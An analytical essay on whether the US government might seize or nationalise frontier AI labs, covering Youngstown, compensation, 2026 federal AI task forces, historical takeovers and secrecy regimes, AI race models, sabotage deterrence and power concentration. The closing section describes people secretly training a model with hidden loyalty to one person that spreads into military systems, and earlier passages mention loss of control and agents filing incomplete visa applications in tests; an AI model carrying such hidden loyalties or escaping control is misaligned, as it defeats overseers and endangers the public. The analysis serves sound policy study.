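The leading case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers across the United States were about to strike. President Truman believed that a steel shortage would endanger soldiers, and on 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president had no power to do this.

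Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that a president's authority to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorised this seizure. Two laws let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. Truman's authority as commander in chief did not extend to taking private property at home to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents this power and decided against it.

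Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three groups. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has said nothing, the outcome is uncertain and depends on the circumstances. A president has the least power when acting against the will of Congress, and courts can then uphold the action only if the Constitution gives the president alone the power to take it. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group.

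If a president seized a frontier lab by executive order, courts would probably put the seizure in the same group as Truman's seizure of the steel mills, where the president acts against the will of Congress. The Defense Production Act once contained a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Congress has since given presidents the power to issue priority orders and control exports, which suggests that it chose less drastic powers. The president's lawyers would reply that Congress has never considered a threat like AGI, so its silence should not count as a refusal. That argument might move the case into the uncertain middle group, but Truman also claimed a wartime emergency, and the Supreme Court still ruled against him.

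A 1948 law on military conscription still lets the president place a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If a plant's owner refuses to fill the order, the president may seize the plant and run it. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre is such a plant and that a military model is such an article. But Congress had shells and tanks in mind, and the power would not apply to a lab that declined to change its commercial product. It also would not give the government the lab's researchers.

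The time a court takes to rule is a bigger weakness than the law itself. *Youngstown* went from seizure to final ruling in 55 days, which was unusually fast, and the steel companies got their mills back in much the same condition. A government that held a lab for 55 days could copy its weights and study its methods. A judge could order the government to return the company and delete the copies, but could not be sure that every copy was gone or undo what officials had learned. *Youngstown* therefore protects a lab properly only if a court stops the seizure within hours or days.

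### What the government would have to pay

Even with an act of Congress, the government must pay for private property it takes for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which normally means the market price on the day of the taking. The government can pay later, and a court decides the amount if the two sides disagree. Ackerman's proposal to give the AI companies' owners nothing would therefore need a constitutional amendment, or a Supreme Court that interpreted the Fifth Amendment very differently.

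Buying all the leading labs might cost the government trillions of dollars. Investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in a single funding round in May 2026, and such rounds usually sell only a small part of a company. Taking Google's AI division without the rest of Google would also require valuing a division that has no share price of its own. A court might also have to decide how much a lab is worth if many of its researchers leave on the day of the takeover. The law generally bases compensation on what the owner has lost, so the government could pay full market value for a company that is worth far less after the takeover.

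Regulating a company costs the government much less than taking ownership of it. A rule that reduces the value of a business usually requires no compensation unless it goes so far that it amounts to taking the property. The government paid nothing under the June order, although Anthropic had to withdraw its two best products. The difference in cost is a strong reason to expect soft nationalisation before hard nationalisation. It also gives officials an incentive to keep adding controls, since they could end up making most of a company's important decisions without having to buy it.

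### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they are voluntary and no court could enforce them. The accord gives the state less control than the Pentagon's contracts do, though a later law could use its text.

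On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, so the deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from 4 October.

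At its first meeting, in mid-October, the group reportedly adopted a charter and asked the president's science council to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). The charter also raises the possibility of a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which would restore part of the reporting system that Trump abolished in 2025. The report is also supposed to cover the dangers of too much regulation.

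Clayton has said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, his example of why reporting might become mandatory was an incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. He also said that companies are responsible when their products hack other people's systems, but none of these remarks suggests that the government should own AI companies.

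The group can only advise the president and has no powers of its own over companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacks authorisation from Congress and a lasting strategy. A related Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, also has no new powers, according to National Law Review's description of its founding memorandum, but it has more immediate tools because prosecutors can already bring cases. Its job is to coordinate those cases, set priorities and write guidance on how companies should comply with the law.

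### The new Congress and the bills that mention nationalisation

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 3 November elections. With a few races still undecided that week, they had at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. The new members take their seats in January. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration.

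These majorities are too small to override Trump's veto, which takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if the Democrats won every undecided race, they would have only 56 senators and 277 representatives. They can still refuse him new funds to buy shares in the labs or a renewal of the Defense Production Act, so he would have to bargain with them for either. A seizure that could survive *Youngstown* would need the support of the president and a majority in each house, and there is no sign of such an agreement in the public record of 2026.

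Proposed legislation has nevertheless mentioned nationalisation. The Cairo Review found the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. The phrase had appeared earlier in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose tasks would include suggesting options to Congress, such as nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

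The bill would therefore have officials consider nationalisation without authorising them to carry it out. The Cairo Review interprets the phrase in Blackburn's draft as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right. Senators from both parties were willing to mention nationalisation in writing, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier.

### China's steering of its labs

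China's government has much more power over private companies, so it has less need to own them. It can require a lab to register its models, and it can also review the lab's security, decide which state customers may buy from it and influence how much computing power it gets. The Communist Party also has its own channels into companies. The Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering" and suggests that China may be further from formal nationalisation than many American analysts assume.

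In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is now a large AI developer, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The US government's percentage stake in Intel is almost ten times as large but came without a board seat.

Besides the risk of losing researchers, Beijing has other reasons to hold back from taking control of its AI labs. The best labs depend on commercial customers and open research, and a law passed in 2025 promises support for private business. The state spends much of its own money on resources that support the labs, for example by telling state-owned companies to build more computing capacity. The Cairo Review has found no evidence that Chinese labs are as deeply involved with the military as American labs, though that may reflect how little China publishes on the subject.

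The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures if a lab becomes indispensable and resists guidance, if a model causes a serious incident, or if a crisis over Taiwan threatens the chip supply. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing, direct instructions and compulsory access for the state. An American lab can challenge such measures in court, as Anthropic did, but a Chinese lab has little chance of winning such a case. The Chinese government can therefore get most of the benefits of ownership while the company remains private.

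## What earlier state takeovers and secrecy rules did

The United States has several times taken over private industries or suppressed private research for security reasons. None of these cases closely matches the takeover of a frontier AI lab, but together they include most of the steps it would involve. The best measurements come from patents, because economists can compare inventions affected by a rule with similar ones that were not. The evidence on takeovers of whole industries is mostly totals of traffic and cost, which mix the effects of government control with those of war.

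| Case | Government's reason | Legal form | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Wartime freight had jammed the network | Temporary possession under a 1916 army law, with rent to the owners | December 1917 to March 1920 |
| Telephones and telegraphs | War communications and a threatened strike | Temporary possession under a resolution of Congress | August 1918 to July 1919 |
| German chemical patents | To weaken German industry | Confiscation, then licences to American companies | Confiscated from 1918, licensed 1919 to 1926 |
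| Patent secrecy orders | To keep useful inventions from the enemy | Orders on private patent applications | July 1940 to November 1945 for most |
| Manhattan Project | Fear of a German bomb | Government plants that private contractors ran | 1942 to 1946 |
| Atomic Energy Act | To keep the bomb from other countries | State monopoly and automatic secrecy | From 1946, looser from 1954 |
| Cryptography | To protect the NSA's ability to read foreign messages | Secrecy orders, export licences and informal pressure | Mid-1970s to 2000 |
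| Bell's patents | An antitrust lawsuit | A settlement that made the patents free to use | From 1956 until the patents expired |

### Railways and telephones under federal control

The US government took over the railways after the companies had failed to fix a freight-car shortage together. By November 1917 the railways were short of about 158,000 cars, while loaded cars stood at the Atlantic ports and empty ones did not return. A board of railway executives had tried to run the lines as one system, but antitrust law hindered it, according to Burns in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*. Antitrust law could also hinder AI labs that wanted to agree on a common limit today.

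The U.S. Congress (1918) set the terms three months after the takeover. Each railway would receive up to its average operating income for the three years to June 1917, and would get its property back in "substantially as good repair". The government kept any income above that amount and covered any shortfall. The owners kept their companies but lost the power to run them, a form of soft nationalisation in which the government paid rent. Financial History (2024) notes that William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary whom President Wilson put in charge, could not direct more than two million workers on his own, so he relied on the people who already ran the railways.

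In 1918 the railways carried about 1.8% more freight than in 1917, itself a record year, while their trains travelled fewer miles. They may have cleared the congestion mainly by sharing terminals and cars, which the companies could have done themselves if the law had let them. The improvement was expensive. McAdoo raised freight rates by 25% to 40%, depending on the region, but the government still lost $1,123.5 million over 26 months, according to an official estimate reported by Time. It paid another $536 million to guarantee the companies' earnings for six months after returning the railways.

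The companies also claimed $768 million for poor maintenance. Cunningham (1921), in *The Railroads under Government Operation. II*, found that upkeep looked adequate in the financial figures but not in physical units. A government that returned a lab to its owners would face a similar argument. Inspectors can count the rails a company has replaced, but measuring whether a research group has fallen behind is much harder.

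McAdoo and his successor asked Congress for five more years of federal control. Congress refused, and the railways went back to their owners on 1 March 1920. About 60% of the period of federal control came after the armistice of November 1918. In Financial History, Martorelli (2024) calls the experiment "reasonably successful, but nonetheless controversial". In the Second World War the railways stayed under private control except for about three weeks around New Year 1944, when President Roosevelt seized them to prevent a strike.

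Control of the telephones and telegraphs went to Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, who had wanted public ownership of them for years. AT&T's managers stayed in place and negotiated favourable terms. Burleson raised long-distance rates and introduced a charge for connecting a telephone. States objected that they had the authority to set rates within their borders, but the Supreme Court upheld his rates in June 1919. Preventing strikes had been one reason for the takeover, but a strike by telephone operators that April cut off telephone service in much of New England for several days. The government returned the wires to their owners after a year, more than eight months of it in peacetime, and Congress let the higher rates continue for up to four more months.

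Both industries went back to private hands because Congress had made the takeover temporary from the start and the owners still held their shares. But the government kept the hydroelectric dam and factories it began building during the war at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make an ingredient of explosives. Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam in 1921. Congress turned him down and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim cites it as a model for public control of computing and electricity. A lab the state takes over may therefore be easier to return to private hands than a data centre or model the state has paid for.

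The railway compensation formula would not suit a frontier lab. A railway's income over the past three years was a fair guide to its income in the next year, but a lab may multiply its revenue within a year and still lose money. The 1918 act let the president agree a different sum where past income was plainly an unfair basis, and that exception would probably apply to most AI companies.

### The atomic monopoly and "born secret"

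The Manhattan Project is the best historical evidence that a state project can be fast. The army took charge in August 1942 and tested a bomb 35 months later, in July 1945. The project spent about $2 billion and had around 130,000 workers at its peak. Much of the speed came from money, because the army paid for several ways of making bomb material at once when nobody knew which would work. No private company was trying to build a bomb, so we can't tell from this case whether a state works faster than private competitors.

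Secrecy inside the Manhattan Project sometimes conflicted with speed. General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on regular meetings for his scientists to discuss the whole design, because they needed one another's results. The meetings helped the work, but they also meant a spy at Los Alamos, such as Klaus Fuchs, could learn a great deal.

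The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, though the CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet project a year or two. Soviet engineers still had to do the difficult work of producing the plutonium, which is the main reason the American lead lasted four years.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the project to a civilian commission and made the commission the owner of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Under the act, information about designing atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power was secret as soon as it existed, unless the commission released it. Normally, information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. The act's doctrine, known as "born secret", applies even to someone who works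 out a weapon design alone, without government money or access to government files.

Automatic secrecy did not stop other countries from building bombs. The act ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had contributed scientists to the wartime project, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. The monopoly also kept American companies from owning reactors. In 1954 Congress wanted a civilian nuclear industry, so it let companies own reactors under licence and see more of the secret information. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The first large American nuclear power station built with private money opened in 1960, four years after Britain opened its first nuclear power station. The monopoly may have caused some of that delay, but cheap coal also gave American companies little reason to hurry.

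Congress has never repealed the secrecy doctrine, but its legal standing is uncertain. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an explanation of the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had put together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court has decided whether the doctrine is compatible with freedom of the press.

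Born secrecy would be harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons. In 1946 almost everyone who knew how to build a bomb had worked for the Manhattan Project, so Congress could bring most of the knowledge under the law at once. Published papers already explain how to train a language model, and researchers in several countries know how to do it. A law could still cover new discoveries, but it would have to separate them from ordinary computer science, and researchers might not know in advance which of their findings it would cover.

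### Secret patents in the Second World War

The best measurements of the harm secrecy does come from wartime patents. In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office forbid inventors to disclose what was in their applications. By June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications filed, on inventions from radar to synthetic materials. Inventors received no patent until the order ended, and had no right of appeal. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 8,475 of the affected applications in government archives and found that 6,353 had become patents by 1979.

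Gross first compared patenting before and after the war among companies that had patents before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order. Those with a larger share of their applications ordered secret were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among companies with fewer than 20 pre-war patents and companies that had no contract with the government's wartime research office. Some of them may have continued to invent without applying for patents, but Gross thinks it more likely that they cut back research, because a switch to trade secrets should have been more common among large companies.

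Gross then measured how much later inventors built on the secret patents. The government had given secrecy orders to better-than-average inventions, so a plain comparison with other patents would mislead. He therefore also used differences in how long the secrecy lasted. The government cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an application from 1940 might have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with non-secret ones of the same type and filing year, then looked at how the difference changed over the war.

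Among companies without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference was mainly in citations from inventions filed three to four years later, and then it faded. Long periods of secrecy therefore seem to have delayed further work but not prevented it permanently. Gross found no such loss for inventions by the government's research contractors, possibly because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers.

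Secrecy also affected sales. Gross searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946.

The policy seems to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross tracked how often 1,143 new words from wartime patent titles appeared in other patents and in the books Google has scanned. Words from secret patents were no more common than the others until 1945, when their use jumped. Other wartime censorship probably helped. The test could not detect spying, and Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, so his result is weak evidence of how well secrecy works against a foreign state determined to steal.

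A frontier lab under a secrecy rule might do better or worse than the average company in this study, depending on whether the government also became its customer. The labs now earn most of their money from the public. If the state forbade them to sell a model and bought nothing from them, they would resemble the companies that suffered most. A diversified company such as Google could move its researchers to other products more easily than a company with only one product.

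### The attempt to restrict cryptography

Of these cases, the restrictions on cryptography covered the technology most like AI models, because software, like model weights, can cross a border in seconds. Until the 1970s, the NSA and its foreign counterparts did most of the serious work on codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a public line.

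In 1977 an NSA employee warned the main professional society of electrical engineers that publishing cryptography research might break arms export law. The researchers continued to publish. The next year the government put secrecy orders on two encryption devices by private inventors, one of them a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew both orders within months after protests. The NSA then asked researchers to send it their papers voluntarily before publication.

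Secrecy had already failed to stop the central idea from spreading. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, had found the same basic methods between 1970 and 1974, and GCHQ kept them secret until 1997. University researchers in America reached them independently by 1977, so the secrecy delayed the public discovery by only a few years.

In the 1990s the US government used export controls to restrict encryption. American companies could generally sell strong encryption at home, but the versions they exported usually had keys of only 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a group of ordinary computers to try them all. In 1995 a French programmer broke one in eight days using computers he had access to at work.

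Strong encryption spread abroad despite the export rules. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. His supporters also printed the program's source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. In a separate case, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is a form of speech. By the time the government lifted most of the controls in 2000, foreign companies were also selling strong encryption.

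The controls left a weakness that outlasted them. Many programs kept the 40-bit and similar export settings for compatibility, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make many websites and browsers use them. This left Americans exposed, as well as the foreigners whose security the rule was meant to weaken.

A government could control frontier AI better than it controlled encryption, because one person with a home computer could write the encryption program PGP but could not train a frontier model. That advantage disappears once somebody publishes or steals the weights, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A lab that wanted to publish its weights might also argue that they are speech, but this would be harder to defend for weights than for source code, because nobody can read weights the way programmers read source code.

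### Opening private knowledge to others

Some governments have forced the owners of knowledge to share it, rather than imposing secrecy. These cases are relevant to the idea of giving rivals access to a company's corpus without taking over the company.

During the First World War, Congress let the government confiscate German-owned patents in the United States. From 1919 to 1926 a foundation licensed 727 chemical patents to 326 American companies at low prices. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) measures the effect using data on 128,953 patents from 1875 to 1939. It divides them into 7,248 narrow subjects and compares how American patenting changed in the 336 subjects with at least one licensed patent and in the rest.

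American inventors produced about 20% more patents in the licensed subjects as a result. French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no such increase, so a general boom in those subjects is a less likely explanation. The licensing does not seem to have discouraged research in Germany, the patent owners' home country, either. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that it was associated with a 28% rise in invention there, perhaps because German companies had new competitors.

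The full effect of confiscating German patents took eight or nine years to appear in America. Patents often leave out practical details. The German company BASF had withheld essential information about its process for making ammonia, and American companies needed nearly a decade to reproduce it. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia failed to make a German gout drug from its confiscated patent. A government that seized an AI lab's papers without its researchers might have the same trouble.

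Licensing Bell's patents brought faster gains. The Bell System, which AT&T headed, provided most American telephone service and made nearly all its own equipment. The government sued in 1949 to break it up, but the Department of Defense lobbied against a break-up because it considered Bell vital to national defence. The government and AT&T settled in 1956. The settlement left Bell whole but required it to license all its existing patents without charge and stay out of other industries.

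*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared citations of Bell's patents with citations of closely matched patents from other companies. Citations of the two groups had followed the same trend before 1956. Watzinger and colleagues' 2017 working paper counts 7,820 freed patents, about 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Over the next five years, other companies' inventions that built on the freed patents increased by 17%. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% among large, old companies. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) gives a rough estimate of up to $5.8 billion for the value of the additional patents.

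All of this increase came in fields such as electronics, where Bell did not control the customers. Telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about, saw none of it. Bell's operating companies kept buying from Bell's own factory and refused to connect other makers' telephones, so a rival that could use the patents still had nobody to sell to. If a court opened Google's text or search data to everyone, companies might likewise use it to build new products while Google's position in search hardly changed.

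### Copies, private money and civilian users

History is a poor guide to AI mainly because a model's weights are so easy to copy. Wilson could return a railway and keep nothing, but an agency that returned a lab might still have copies of its models. Leaks would also do more damage, because someone who steals a model's weights can use the model as soon as the chips are ready. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union had to build huge plants before it had a bomb, and the American chemists with German patents needed years of practice.

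A stolen model, however, goes out of date much faster than a bomb design. A four-year delay was valuable in 1945 because the first bombs would still be powerful when it ended. Open-weight models now follow the best closed ones within months, so even perfect secrecy about one model might preserve an advantage for less than a year. To preserve it for longer, secrecy would have to cover each new model and the methods behind it, which means restricting researchers continuously, as the Atomic Energy Act did.

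Frontier labs are also funded differently from the Manhattan Project. The government paid for the project, which would cost roughly $36 billion at today's prices, while the labs depend on investors who expect a share of the profits. Many of those investors would stop investing if they expected a takeover, and the government would then have to pay for the chips as well as the company. The railway losses suggest that running costs could also be higher than officials expect, even if most of the staff stay.

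AI models are also already widely used by civilians, and in that respect the railways and telephones are a better comparison than the atomic bomb. Both networks served the public throughout federal control, under largely the same managers, so a government could probably take over a popular chatbot without switching it off. But secrecy would be much harder to keep than in the Manhattan Project, because foreign labs could distil any model the public can use.

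## What a single state project would do to safety, rivalry and power

If Congress let the government buy the leading American labs and merge them into one project, foreign spies would have fewer models to steal but more reason to steal them. The merger would end the race between American companies but might intensify the one with China. A president would command the strongest AI systems in the country, and officials would have to manage research that companies manage now.

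### Guarding one project instead of several

Part of the security case for a merger is that it would leave one target for theft instead of several. If four labs each had a 20% chance of losing a leading model's weights in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 59%. A single project with twice each lab's risk would have a 40% chance. But the same foreign agency would probably attack all four labs with similar methods, so the thefts would not be independent and the combined risk would be lower than 59%.

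*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that a merged project would have more money for security and closer access to the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might try harder and start earlier. A very large project could even have more weak points than several small ones, because larger projects have more employees and buildings. The government could also protect several labs to the same standard, or require them to protect themselves.

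Forethought's researchers think a single project's model weights would be harder to steal, but they don't know whether this would outweigh the stronger motive to steal them. They expect a merger to give more protection against terrorists and small states than against China. That seems right, since China has the means to overcome better defences and the most to gain.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that concentrating the work for secrecy would also expose it to a single military strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine the project as a compound in the American desert, which any rival with satellites could find. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.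 The government could spread the computers over several sites, but each site would then need its own guards and security systems.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams compete to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

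A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care which team succeeds when e is 0, and it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to the team, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is ε/n, which is the added risk of disaster multiplied by the chance that this team wins. When gain and cost are equal, no team has a reason to change its choice, and this gives:

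s = µ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. Enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) affect the risk only through their product, so a merger reduces the risk if it cuts the number of teams by a larger factor than it raises enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when each team knows its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these results:

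| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

If five labs became two state projects and enmity stayed the same, the risk would fall in every column. If enmity also doubled, most of that benefit would disappear, or all of it with full information. If three teams became two while enmity doubled, the risk would rise in every column.

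Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 reduces that risk to 20%.

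The percentages are not forecasts. Setting µ to 1 was arbitrary, and a higher value, which makes skill count for more than risk-taking, lowers every nonzero figure in the table. The model also assumes the same enmity between all teams, but American labs probably mind losing to each other less than losing to China. An American merger would not reduce the number of Chinese labs either, and three of the eight companies in the September ranking were Chinese.

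### Rivalry at home and with China

*Racing to the Precipice* leaves out some benefits of competition. Forethought notes that rival labs examine each other's systems and publish safety research partly to look more responsible. Regulation could also restrain a race between companies, and teams inside a single project might still race each other. A merger would therefore make the domestic race less dangerous, but perhaps not much less dangerous than a race between well-regulated companies.

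A single state project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Combining the labs' chips might increase the American lead and give the project more time to pause for safety work. But China might respond by merging its own labs, or by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically hard.

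The strongest argument for government control is that every additional project adds another chance of a reckless release or deliberate misuse. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from an online forum, makes this argument and adds that governments are usually more patient than companies. It cites the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while they were rivals. The essay leaves open whether these advantages would outweigh a more hostile race between states.

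### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the main military reason for a state project is also a reason against it. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it, and that states understand this and act to survive. On those assumptions, China would have to see an American project as a threat to its existence, because a decisive advantage would include the power to prevent nuclear retaliation. Chinese leaders might then judge a limited attack on American data centres less dangerous than waiting.

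Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but electricity use, chip supplies and researchers' activities would probably reveal it. Or China might believe it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for caution. Chinese espionage would shrink the American lead, and preventing it would give China more reason to attack.

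If an AI system could give one project a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be extremely dangerous, because the system could defeat every army. A project could get that far ahead of all the others only if its AI improved very quickly, and its developers would then have little time to find out whether their methods of control still worked.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance the other will too.

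That result depends heavily on the payoff for winning alone. A state that valued it at 9 instead of 2 would hold back only if it thought the other state was more likely than not to do the same. If it valued winning alone above 10, it would race whatever the other state did. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they think even the winner would probably face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. Someone who thought an American victory would go well would choose a much higher number.

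Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. In it, the American government expects a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, so it goes ahead. Inspections that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10% would reverse the decision, which is why Katzke and Futerman want an agreement that both sides can verify. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use another mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

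The trap applies to any project that aims at dominance, whoever owns it. China would have similar reasons to fear a private lab that raced for superintelligence with government support, and less reason to fear a state project that accepted inspections and a limit on its speed. Foreign inspectors might find a single project easier to check than several companies.

### Deterrence through sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, expect a rival to sabotage an American project before it considers war. They argue in their paper that a rival would have reason to act whether the Americans controlled their superintelligence or lost control of it. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War.

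A rival would probably start with spying, then bribe or blackmail insiders to damage the training data, or have hackers quietly weaken the model during training. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think each side should know in advance which project would provoke which response. They also want large data centres kept far from cities, and governments to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

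Hendrycks and colleagues reject a race for an AI monopoly because officials who feared losing might accept a much higher risk of disaster than they otherwise would. They fear that these officials would accept at least a 10% risk of losing control. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly thought a risk of more than three in a million of igniting the atmosphere would be too high.

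The most serious objection to deterring rival AI projects with the threat of sabotage is that the standoff might not be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that sabotage could slow the most advanced projects but probably could not stop progress permanently. The threat could also lead to military escalation. If labs became very hard to hack, only missiles would remain as a deterrent, and a state would have to choose between bombing a rival's data centre and doing nothing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also cites a reply by David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on what would have to change for the scheme to meet the conditions for deterrence.

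It is also hard to know when to act. A missile launch is obvious, but a training run that will produce a decisive advantage may look much like one that will produce a better chatbot. Labs in both countries have kept releasing stronger models since the paper came out in March 2025, so any existing deterrence has not stopped ordinary progress. A state project that declared superintelligence as its aim would remove some of this uncertainty, so it would be more likely to provoke sabotage than a company with mainly commercial aims.

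### Who would command the strongest systems

A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and civil servants, and even dictators depend on them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check on power by doing the work of people who might refuse.

*AI-enabled coups* describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that obeyed only that leader. Someone inside a project could secretly train a model to serve one person, and the loyalty might pass unnoticed into military and government systems built on that model. Or a few officials could keep the best systems for themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design to prepare a coup. Its summary names leaders of AI projects as likely plotters,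 alongside heads of state and military officials, so keeping the labs private would not remove the danger.

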